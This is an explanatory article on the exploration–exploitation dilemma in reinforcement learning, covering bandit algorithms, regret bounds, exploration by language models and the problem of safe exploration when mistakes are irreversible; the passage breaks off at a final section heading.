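# The exploration–exploitation dilemma in reinforcement learning and the problem of safe exploration

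## The dilemma, the multi-armed bandit and regret

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner finds out what to do by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody shows it the right action, and Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), traces the field's characteristic difficulty to this fact. A reward gives information only about the action taken, so the learner has to try other actions to find out whether they would have given a higher reward. Exploration is taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. Exploitation is taking the action that looks best on current information. A single action cannot do both, and a learner that only ever does one will fail at the task.

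The general setting is the Markov decision process, a model in which actions bring rewards and also change the learner's state. At each step the learner observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then produces a reward r and a next state s′ with probability p(s′, r | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as games of chess, after which the environment resets. Sutton and Barto's example of a Markov decision process is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. Searching finds more cans than waiting for someone to bring one, but it drains the battery. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run out of power and need to be rescued, which gives a reward of −3.

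The multi-armed bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. The learner repeatedly chooses among actions ("arms") whose average rewards are unknown, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, with the arms as several levers. A doctor choosing between experimental treatments for a series of patients faces the same problem. The learner's choices don't affect the arms' future rewards, so the only reason to choose an arm that looks poor is to learn about it. Researchers therefore still use the bandit to study exploration in isolation. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a study of how well language models explore, uses it as a minimal "unit test" for new strategies.

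### Two coins at a dollar a head

In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), the statistician Herbert Robbins presented the dilemma as a simple coin-tossing problem. A player has two coins of unknown bias and a fixed number of tosses, and gets $1 for each head and nothing for tails. Which coin should the player toss each time to win as much as possible on average? Only the winnings count, not whether the player identifies the better coin. Robbins saw this as a simplified version of the question of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience".

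A player who knew which coin was better would toss it every time. Robbins measured a rule by how far its average reward per toss falls short of that player's in the long run.

The simplest rule is to pick a coin at random and stick with it. This picks the wrong coin half the time, so the average loss per toss is half the difference between the coins' biases. The loss is largest, at 50 cents a toss, when one coin always lands heads and the other never does.

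A better rule is to stay with a coin after heads and switch after tails. A run on a coin with probability p of heads lasts 1/(1 − p) tosses on average, so the better coin gets longer runs. Robbins showed that this rule loses at most 3 − 2√2 dollars a toss, or about 17.2 cents, and that the worst case is a pair of coins with biases 0 and about 0.586. A pair with biases 0 and 1 is not the worst because the player finds the sure coin within two tosses and never leaves it. With 0 and 0.586, the player keeps leaving the better coin after tails and each time wastes a toss on the coin that never lands heads.

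This rule uses only the last toss, so it doesn't improve with experience. With coins of biases 0.6 and 0.5, which the rest of this section also uses, it loses 4.4 cents a toss by Robbins's formula, only slightly better than the 5 cents lost by picking at random.

So the player should use the whole record. One way is to follow the leader, which means always tossing the coin with the higher average so far, but on its own this rule can leave the player stuck with the worse coin. Suppose the player tosses each coin once, and the 0.6 coin lands tails while the 0.5 coin lands heads, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The better coin now has an average of zero, and the worse coin's average can never fall to zero because it has already landed heads once. The player therefore has at least a one in five chance of never tossing the better coin again and losing an average of ten cents a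 toss forever.

Robbins's solution was to follow the leader except on certain tosses, chosen in advance, when the player must toss a given coin regardless of the record. These forced trials continue indefinitely for both coins but become increasingly rare, so their share of all tosses shrinks to zero. For example, the player could have to toss the first coin on tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the second on tosses 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. That makes 199 forced trials in the first 10,000 tosses, about 2%, and 1,999 in the first million, about 0.2%.

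This works because the forced trials never stop, so the player tosses each coin infinitely often and, by the strong law of large numbers, each coin's average converges to its true bias. If the biases differ, the averages are in the right order from some toss onward. After that, the player loses money only on forced trials of the worse coin, which make up a vanishing share of all tosses, so the average loss per toss goes to zero. This holds for any two coins, and for any two sources of reward that have an average. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir of the statistician, record that the strategy became the prototype for a class of rules in control engineering, under the name "certainty equivalence control with forcing".

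Robbins's proof does not establish how quickly the average loss falls. It might reach a tenth of a cent after a thousand tosses or after a billion. Robbins also asked which rule has the smallest worst-case loss for a given number of tosses, but left this harder question open.

### Regret

To compare speeds it helps to look at the total loss instead of the average. Regret is the reward a learner loses, in total, compared with always choosing the best action. Write μₐ for the average reward of arm a and M for the largest of these averages. The gap of an arm is the difference Δₐ = M − μₐ, and Tₐ(n) is the number of times the learner has pulled arm a in the first n rounds. Then the regret after n rounds is

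R(n) = n·M − E[total reward] = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Tₐ(n)],

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over all arms. The second form follows from the first because each pull of arm a costs Δₐ on average, and pulls of the best arm cost nothing. If a player is expected to toss the 0.5 coin 500 times, the regret is 500 × 0.1 = 50 heads. The formula turns a question about money into one about counting: how often does the learner pull each inferior arm?

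Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to n. The learner then keeps losing the same amount per round, as with Robbins's first two rules and with unaided follow-the-leader. Robbins's third rule has sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per round goes to zero. Sublinear regret can grow at very different rates. Under the schedule of squares, the forced trials of the worse coin alone lose about 10 heads in 10,000 tosses and 100 in a million, a loss that grows like the square root of n. Going from 10,000 tosses to a million multiplies linear regret by 100, square-root regret by 10 and logarithmic regret by 1.5. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so logarithmic growth is the target.

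### Exploring at random: epsilon-greedy

The most familiar exploration rule, epsilon-greedy, explores at random instead of on a fixed schedule like Robbins's. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the arm with the highest average reward so far (the "greedy" choice), and with probability ε it picks any arm with equal probability. With ε = 0, the rule is the same as follow-the-leader.

Sutton and Barto compared three values of ε on what they call the ten-armed testbed, a set of 2,000 randomly generated bandit problems with ten arms each. They drew each arm's true value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward for each pull was the arm's true value plus normal noise, also with variance 1. They ran each method on every problem for 1,000 steps and averaged the results over the 2,000 runs.

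The greedy learner improved slightly faster than the others at first, then leveled off at a reward of about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the other two-thirds, its first samples of the best arm were poor and it never tried that arm again. With ε = 0.1, the learner usually found the best arm earlier than with ε = 0.01, but it could never choose that arm more than 91% of the time, because 90% of its choices were greedy and only a tenth of the random ones landed on the best arm. With ε = 0.01, the learner improved more slowly but could reach 99.1%, and Sutton and Barto note that it would eventually overtake the ε = 0.1 learner.

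These results depend on how noisy the rewards are. Sutton and Barto point out that exploration should help even more with a reward variance of 10 instead of 1, but that without noise, one pull of each arm would reveal its value and the greedy learner might well do best.

A problem similar to the greedy failure occurs in training language models. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), these models explore mostly through the randomness in how they sample each next token, or fragment of text. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, so the model tries a narrower range of answers, which leaves fewer alternatives to reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this loop in one run of a search agent. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. This is only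 one run, but the mechanism is general enough that the guide recommends logging entropy from the first step.

A learner can also explore without random choices if its initial reward estimates are too high. Sutton and Barto set every initial estimate on the testbed to +5, far above any arm's likely reward, and had the learner choose greedily. Whichever arm it pulled, the reward was lower than expected and the estimate dropped, so the learner switched to another arm still estimated at +5. It did worse than epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 at first and better later. Sutton and Barto call this a simple trick, and it has two weaknesses. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that when rewards are noisy, a good action can get a low estimate by bad luck and never recover, because nothing sends the learner back to it. The second weakness is that the initial optimism is temporary,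 so if the arms change after it fades, nothing prompts the learner to explore again.

Changing rewards are a problem for epsilon-greedy too, even though it never stops exploring, because it averages all of an arm's past rewards. An arm that gave high rewards for thousands of rounds keeps a high average long after its rewards drop. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that when the rewards change just once in T rounds, the worst-case regret of epsilon-greedy is at least T/8 for every choice of ε. A larger ε shortens the delay in noticing the change but means more random pulls beforehand. Sutton and Barto change the averaging instead. After each reward R, the learner moves its estimate Q to Q + α(R − Q), with a constant α between 0 and 1, so that older rewards count for less. With α = 0.1, a reward from twenty pulls ago counts about an eighth as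 much as the latest one. They consider changing rewards the normal case in reinforcement learning, because even in a fixed environment the value of an action shifts as the learner's policy changes.

If the rewards do stay fixed, a player with a constant ε keeps exploring at the same rate long after learning which coin is better, so the losses never stop. With the 0.6 and 0.5 coins and ε = 0.1, once the averages are in the right order, the player tosses the worse coin only by random choice, with probability 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. Each such toss loses 0.1 heads on average. The expected loss is therefore small, at 0.005 heads a toss, but it adds up to 50 heads in 10,000 tosses and 5,000 in a million.

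The solution is to let ε shrink at the right rate. If the chance of a random toss at toss n is proportional to 1/n, both coins still get endless trials, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, and Robbins's argument still holds. But the sum grows only like the logarithm of n, and so does the expected loss from exploring. If ε shrinks much faster, like 1/n², the expected number of random tosses is finite, and the player can again get stuck on the wrong coin. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the player loses more than necessary. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) proves that when ε falls like 1/√n, the loss is at least on the order of √n.

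Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that the 1/n schedule achieves logarithmic regret. For K arms they set ε to cK/(d²n), capped at 1, where c is a constant to be tuned and d is a number no larger than the smallest gap between the best arm and an inferior one. For the two coins, with d = 0.1 and c = 5 (roughly where their guarantee begins to hold), that means 1,000 purely random tosses followed by an ε of 1,000/n. This schedule loses about 165 heads to random tosses in the first 10,000 tosses and about 395 in the first million. The fixed ε of 0.1 loses only 50 heads in the first 10,000, and the two break even near 50,000 tosses. Logarithmic regret describes long-run performance, so a schedule that achieves it may be the wrong choice for a short experiment.

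To set the schedule, the learner also needs d, a lower bound on the gap, which depends on the averages it is trying to learn. Auer and colleagues ran the rule on seven sets of arms for 100,000 plays each, supplying the true gap every time, and still found no value of c that worked reasonably well on all seven. Epsilon-greedy almost always beat the other rules they tried when c was tuned for each set, but its performance fell quickly when c was poorly chosen. It also did worse when there were many inferior arms of very different quality, because a random choice is as likely to pick a very poor arm as one that is nearly the best. Epsilon-greedy ignores how much the learner already knows about an arm and what pulling it might do, which matters much more when some actions cause irreversible harm.

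## Upper confidence bounds, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index

The 1985 theorem of Lai and Robbins sets a minimum on how much a generally good rule must explore. "Generally good" needs a definition, because a player who always tosses the first coin has no regret whenever the first coin happens to be better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give one for arms that pay 1 or 0, like coins. Whatever the arms' averages, the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm must grow more slowly than nᵃ for every a > 0, however small. Every rule that meets this condition satisfies

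lim inf R(n) / ln n ≥ Σₐ Δₐ / kl(μₐ, M) as n → ∞,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence that one toss of a coin with bias p gives against the bias being q. For the coins with biases 0.6 and 0.5 it is about 0.0204, so the player must toss the worse coin about 49 ln n times. In a million tosses, that is about 680 tosses of the worse coin, which yield about 68 fewer heads than the better coin would give on average.

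The logarithm arises because the player risks giving up on the better coin. Suppose the player abandons the 0.5 coin after m tosses. If its bias were really just above 0.6, this would be a mistake, and the loss would be proportional to n. To do well in that case too, the player can stop only when the chance of such a mistake has fallen to about 1/n. The probability that a coin slightly better than 0.6 gives results typical of a 0.5 coin shrinks roughly like e^(−m·kl), which reaches 1/n when m = ln n / kl. Since ln n grows without limit, the player can never permanently stop tossing the worse coin.

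The bound is asymptotic, so it need not hold for any particular number of tosses. For 100 tosses, the formula gives 226 tosses of the worse coin, which is impossible.

### Upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins also introduced a way to reach the bound, which later authors simplified. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in the same 2002 paper as their epsilon-greedy schedule. The learner pulls each arm once and from then on takes the arm with the highest score, where the score of arm j is

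(average reward of arm j) + √(2 ln n / nⱼ).

Here n is the total number of pulls so far, nⱼ is the number of pulls of arm j, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks when the learner pulls arm j and grows slowly when it pulls other arms, so the learner eventually tries every arm again.

Suppose coin A has landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses and coin B 5 times in 10. With n = 110, A scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91 and B scores 0.50 + 0.97 = 1.47, so UCB1 tosses B. A coin's bias cannot exceed 1, so B's score means only that its bias is still almost entirely uncertain after ten tosses. If B keeps landing heads half the time, UCB1 tosses it 48 more times before A's score is higher.

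Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the principle behind this "optimism in face of uncertainty". The learner considers every environment that is plausible given the data, picks the most favorable one, and takes the action that would be best in it. If the optimism is justified, the learner gets a high reward, and if not, it learns that the arm is worse than it seemed. This reasoning assumes that the learner can tolerate a bad outcome when its optimism is wrong.

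The regret of UCB1 after n rounds is at most

Σₐ ((8/Δₐ) ln n + 2),

again summing over the inferior arms. This holds for every n, unlike the Lai–Robbins bound. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove it by asking what must have gone wrong when the learner pulls an inferior arm. Perhaps the best arm has had such bad luck that its score is below its true average, or the inferior arm has had such good luck that its average is too high by more than the bonus. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/t³ at round t, and these probabilities add up to a small constant over all rounds. Otherwise the learner must have pulled the inferior arm fewer than 8 ln n / Δₐ² times. Beyond that number, the bonus is at most half the gap, and the arm's score can't reach the best arm's true average without unusual luck. Multiplying 8 ln n / Δₐ² pulls by a loss of Δₐ each gives the main term.

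For the two coins, the guaranteed limit on regret is 80 ln n + 2, or about 1,100 heads in a million tosses, which is 16 times the Lai–Robbins minimum. Much of the difference arises because the proof is loose and the bonus is larger than necessary. Garivier and Cappé showed in 2011 that with a bonus only slightly more than half as large, regret grows at close to (1/(2Δₐ)) ln n per inferior arm. For the coins, this is 5 ln n, compared with the minimum of 4.9 ln n. Their KL-UCB rule, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compute the score, matches the minimum for coins of any bias.

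The UCB1 guarantee becomes useless as the gap approaches zero, because 8/Δₐ grows without limit. But an arm with a small gap also adds little regret, at most n·Δₐ over n pulls. Together, these bounds limit the regret to the order of √(nK ln n) for K arms, whatever the gaps. Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithm in 2009 with a modified rule, MOSS, whose worst-case regret is of order √(nK). No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, which largely settles the worst-case question that Robbins left open in 1952.

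All these bounds concern regret averaged over many runs. A single run of UCB1 can do much worse, and the probability that its regret is proportional to the number of rounds n falls only polynomially as n grows. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, this is essentially unavoidable for rules that aren't given n in advance. Controlling the average is reasonable when the worst outcome is a gambling loss, but less reasonable when it is an accident.

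### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the oldest of the three rules in 1933, in the first paper on the bandit problem. He had clinical trials in mind. The learner starts with a prior for each coin, a probability distribution over its possible biases, usually with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each toss it updates that coin's prior to a posterior, the distribution given the results so far. To choose a coin, it draws one random value from each posterior and tosses the coin with the highest draw.

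In the example, A's posterior has a mean of 0.598 and a standard deviation of 0.048, while B's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.139. B's draw is higher about one time in four, so Thompson sampling tosses B with that probability, whereas UCB1 is certain to toss it. If B had landed heads 50 times in 100, the probability would be only about 8%. Thompson sampling always chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best under the learner's current beliefs, so exploration fades without a schedule. This is the main difference from epsilon-greedy, which spreads its random tosses evenly across all arms.

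Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling in 2012, almost eighty years after the method was proposed. In the same year, Kaufmann and colleagues showed that its regret essentially matches UCB1's guarantee. These results hold for any fixed biases of the arms, even though the method uses a prior. Interest in Thompson sampling had already revived by then, mainly because the prior makes it easy to include existing knowledge about the arms.

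### The Gittins index

UCB1 and Thompson sampling have good regret bounds, but neither is the solution to an optimization problem. Treetanthiploet (2021), in *Stochastic Control Approach to the Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, explains why such a problem is hard to state. If each coin's bias is a fixed number, the best strategy is to toss the better coin, and standard probability theory has no way to express that the player doesn't know which one it is. Putting a prior on the biases solves this, because the player can then look for the strategy with the highest expected reward averaged over the prior.

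In the version that Gittins and Jones studied, the player discounts the future. Each reward counts β times as much as one a round earlier, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.9, the whole future is worth as much as ten immediate rounds. In principle the player could work out the best strategy by considering every combination of results on every arm, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Gittins's theorem avoids this by giving each arm a number that depends on that arm alone. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019), in *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty*, define the index for costs. For rewards it is

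G = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[βr₁ + β²r₂ + … + β^τ r_τ] / E[β + β² + … + β^τ],

where r₁, r₂, … are the arm's next rewards and τ is the round at which the player stops, by a rule that uses only the results so far. The index is therefore the best achievable ratio of discounted reward to discounted time. The theorem states that always playing the arm with the highest index maximizes the expected discounted reward.

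An untried coin's bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Its expected bias is 0.5, so committing to a single toss gives a ratio of 0.5. Stopping at the first tail raises the ratio to about 0.68 at β = 0.9, because the player stays longer with good coins than with bad ones. The best stopping rule also tolerates some tails after a run of heads, which raises the ratio to about 0.70. The chance to learn is worth about 0.20 heads per toss, so the player should prefer the untried coin to one known to land heads 65% of the time.

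A proof by Weber shows why choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal. In it, a casino charges for each pull. Each arm's charge starts at its index, the highest charge at which a player who may stop at any time can still expect to break even. When results are so poor that the player would stop, the casino lowers that arm's charge to its new index, just enough to keep the player going. On these terms, no strategy can expect to earn more than it pays in charges. No arm's charge ever rises, and early payments count most, so the player pays the largest discounted total by always taking the arm with the highest charge, which is the same as following the index. This strategy also breaks even exactly, because it never leaves an arm whose index is above its charge. Its expected reward therefore equals the largest total that any strategy could pay.

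The argument requires independent arms, so that results on one arm give no information about another. An arm's state must also change only when the player pulls it, and discounting must be geometric, by the same factor every round. Otherwise an arm's charges would depend on what the player did with other arms or on the current round. A clinical trial violates independence if two of its drugs work by the same mechanism.

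Even when all the conditions hold, the optimal player may settle on the worse arm forever. Suppose the player knows that one coin lands heads 75% of the time and has never tossed the other. At β = 0.9, the known coin's index is 0.75 and the untried coin's is 0.70, so the player tosses the known coin. Neither index changes after the toss, so the player makes the same choice in every later round. The untried coin has a one in four chance of being better, and in that case regret grows linearly. The choice is still optimal because a head fifty rounds from now counts for only half a percent of a head today. At β = 0.99, stopping at the first tail already gives the untried coin a ratio of 0.79, so the player would try it. For coins A and B, with 60 heads in 100 tosses and 5 in 10, a player with β = 0.9 tosses A.

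The index otherwise resembles an upper confidence bound, since it adds a bonus for uncertainty to the expected reward. Cohen and Treetanthiploet cite Lattimore's proof that a Gittins strategy can also achieve regret of the lowest possible order. Lattimore's version has a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, which removes the reason to settle early.

### Exploration by language models

During training, language models rely on much cruder exploration. The model gives each possible next token v a score z_v and picks it with probability proportional to e^(z_v/τ), where τ is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the choices more widely. Many developers also add an entropy bonus to the training objective, proportional to

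H = −Σᵥ π(v) ln π(v),

where π(v) is the probability of token v. H is largest when all tokens are equally likely, so the bonus penalizes certainty. Neither method keeps track of what the model has already tried, which makes them closer to epsilon-greedy than to UCB1. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out, a model can produce many differently worded solutions that all follow the same strategy.

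In entropy collapse, the narrowing described earlier happens rapidly and leaves nearly all the probability on a few tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies consistently find it in training with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens that training rewards for doing better than expected. Once the answers in a group are alike, the model learns little from comparing them, which limits how long training stays useful, according to *STARE* (2026). Raising the temperature only delays the collapse. But falling entropy is not always harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the model may be losing errors, redundant wordings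 or valuable alternative solutions, and that total entropy doesn't show which.

The entropy bonus is an unreliable remedy. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, argue that it spreads probability across a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which make no sense at a given point. If a fraction ε of the probability goes to such tokens at each step, the chance that an answer of T tokens contains none of them is (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, that is 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096. In their tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, a mild bonus helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt when the limit was 4,096 or more. They argue that one wrong step can ruin a whole chain of reasoning, whereas an agent in a simple grid world can often recover from a bad move. Their method spreads probability only among tokens that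 are already plausible under the model, and it did better than the standard bonus.

A trained model can also act as the agent in a bandit problem, seeing past results and choosing what to try next. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), which covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, found that models often committed early to inferior arms unless they were explicitly prompted to explore. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models delegate arithmetic questions to either of two assistants, whose success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 matched the odds of the two coins. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to choose one assistant almost every time, often the worse one. Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better assistant reliably, since even after 25 tries of each, the averages would be in the wrong order about a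 quarter of the time. But the models settled within the first few rounds, when they had hardly any evidence, while a UCB rule kept trying both and mostly ended up with the better assistant.

A language model's choices can depend more on the names of the arms than on their rewards. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models an easy problem with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 and, in the main comparison, no noise. They scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored about 0.15, the same as UCB1, while OLMo-3.1-32B scored between 0.29 and 0.47. When the worst arm was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's reached 1.00 in one scenario. Gemini was mostly unaffected by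 the labels, but it scored 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task with misleading descriptions. With only ten runs per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the largest effects are far too big to be due to chance. The models were also more likely to explore after negative rewards than after positive ones, although adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which arm is best.

Newer models can explore too little or too much. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated search for a good protein, with 60 noisy measurements to use on new candidates or on re-testing old ones. Only the quality of the final pick counted. On an artificial set of candidates, two scripted rules used 24% and 38% of their measurements for re-tests. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%, so they tried few new candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro used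 only 14% and often chose its winner on a single lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44%, was closest to the scripted rules. All five made worse final picks than the simpler scripted rule, with true values of 7.62 to 7.76 against 7.87. The comparison somewhat favors that rule, because Karim and Keon chose its re-testing rate after seeing which worked best. On one set of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the rule, though the lead was uncertain. The models that re-tested too much seem to have run out of new candidates to propose, since giving them a list of untried ones reduced their re-testing.

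Karim and Keon gave the models no tools and no memory beyond the record of earlier rounds, so a better-equipped agent might do better. Longer reasoning before each choice might also help, but Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that it helps much more with interpreting evidence than with gathering it. In their task, people and models sampled from four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then had to name the 90% button. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched or surpassed people at interpreting the evidence, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to sample.

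## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

In a bandit, a bad pull loses one round's reward and leaves the arms unchanged. In other settings, mistakes can do lasting harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the running example of an office cleaning robot, which should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A program that explores badly in an Atari game only loses points, but a robot helicopter can hit the ground. Some actions destroy the learner or trap it in states with poor reward. Safe exploration means learning by trial without taking actions whose harm is unacceptable or irreversible. The problem arises even when the designers have specified exactly the right reward, because the learner doesn't yet know what its actions do.

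The usual exploration rules do not account for danger. With ε = 0.1 and ten possible actions, one of which is to mop the outlet, an epsilon-greedy robot mops the outlet on average at least once every hundred steps, even after learning that the result is terrible. R-max, an optimistic method for Markov decision processes, treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward. Like UCB1, it favors an action because it has little data on it.

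More capable exploration can be more dangerous. Suppose a ledge lies three steps from a robot's usual route, and the robot can move in four directions. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, it takes any given wrong step with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025, and three in a row toward the ledge about once in 64,000 tries. Some methods instead follow one exploratory plan for many steps, which makes the robot more likely to reach distant rewards but also more likely to reach the ledge. Amodei and colleagues warn that consistently following a bad plan may do more harm than moving at random.

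Engineers often program safeguards by hand. For example, a fixed rule can override a helicopter's learned policy near the ground and make the helicopter climb. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For a learner that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, there are probably too many possible disasters to list.

Yet people often avoid danger with very little information. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about them. It takes only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. UCB1 and epsilon-greedy do not use such knowledge, since they estimate an action's value only from the rewards it has already given. Most of the remedies that the paper lists, such as demonstrations, simulators and human overseers, supply it.

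### Walking along a cliff

Even without traps, exploration can change which behavior is best. Sutton and Barto place a learner on a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge, between the start and the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the learner to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff, and a longer one keeps away from it.

They compared two learning methods, both with epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1. Each method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step that gives reward R and leads to state s′, it moves the estimate toward a target:

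- Q-learning: R + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: R + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the learner actually takes next

Q-learning values each state as if the learner will make no more random moves. It learned the route along the cliff edge, which is best once exploration stops, but random moves sometimes sent it over the cliff while it was still exploring. With a 2.5% chance of falling at each of ten squares, the chance of falling during a crossing is about 22%. Sarsa's estimates take the random moves into account, so it learned a longer route and collected more reward per episode. If ε gradually shrinks, both methods eventually learn the edge route.

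Sarsa learns to keep away from the cliff only by falling off it, because the reward of −100 for falling is its only information about the cliff. It can learn this way because every fall returns the agent to the start. If the first fall were permanent, neither Sarsa nor Q-learning could use what it had learned.

### The assumption of recoverability

Liaw and Plaut point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) that nearly all theory of exploration assumes a learner can recover from any error. In bandits, limiting the rewards is enough to ensure this. UCB1's guarantee requires rewards between 0 and 1, so a bad pull can lose at most 1. In Markov decision processes, theorists usually assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that the learner can get from every state to every other. The second assumption is recoverability, which papers often call ergodicity. The can-collecting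 robot satisfies it because someone rescues the robot whenever its battery runs out.

Without recoverability, there is a simple argument against any general guarantee:

1. To do well in every possible environment, a learner must try every action, because any untried action might be the best one.
2. Some possible environments contain traps.
3. Without outside information, the learner can't tell whether an untried action leads to a trap or a prize.

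No learner can therefore guarantee both low regret and safety in every environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem hopeless for a learner that can only learn about actions by trying them. The Lai–Robbins bound also implies that a good learner can never permanently stop tossing the worse coin, but in that setting each extra toss loses little reward.

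### A prize or a trap

An example with two actions shows how large the loss must be. A known action pays 0.5 a step. An untried action leads forever to a state that pays either 0.9 a step (a prize) or 0 (a trap), and the learner has n steps in total. Until it tries the unknown action, it receives 0.5 a step in both cases and learns nothing. A strategy therefore amounts to deciding when to try the action, if ever, possibly at random. Let f be the expected fraction of the n steps that the learner spends in the new state, with f = 0 if it never tries. Its regret is

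- 0.4(1 − f)n if the action leads to the prize, because each step of delay costs 0.4
- 0.5fn if it leads to the trap, because each step there costs 0.5

Raising f lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the worst-case regret is smallest when the two are equal, at f = 4/9. Every strategy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least 2n/9, where n is the horizon. Over a million steps, that is about 222,000, compared with the Lai–Robbins minimum of about 68 for the two coins. One strategy that achieves 2n/9 is to try the action at once with probability 4/9, which means a 4/9 chance of permanent ruin if the action is a trap.

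Liaw and Plaut prove a similar result for a learner that may decline to act. Declining always gives a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, and the possible loss from acting grows by up to L for each unit of distance between the current situation and familiar ones. Suppose the learner faces T situations, all at distance T from anything familiar. Acting might earn 1 every time, in which case a learner that never acts misses a total reward of T. It might instead lose about LT every time, in which case acting even once brings a loss of that size. The learner therefore cannot avoid regret proportional to T.

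A learner with a prior can at least calculate whether the risk is worth taking. If q is the probability that the untried action is a trap, trying it yields an average of 0.9(1 − q) a step, which is more than 0.5 when q is below 4/9. At q = 0.4, a learner that maximizes expected reward accepts a 40% chance of permanent ruin to raise its expected reward from 0.50 to 0.54 a step. This is the correct balance of exploration and exploitation for that reward and prior, so a correct balance can still be unsafe. Designers who consider ruin unacceptable have to make the reward reflect that. If the trap gave −100 a step instead of 0, the learner would try the action only when q was below about 0.4%.

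The probabilities also have to be right. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a test with two arms, one of which occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. Bayesian learners whose prior wrongly treated the world as mostly safe kept pulling the dangerous arm, and Thompson sampling only slightly reduced their regret. A more cautious learner, which doesn't commit to a single probability that the world is dangerous, avoided most of this loss. When the world was fairly safe, its caution gave it substantially higher regret than the others.

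### Why curiosity kills the cat

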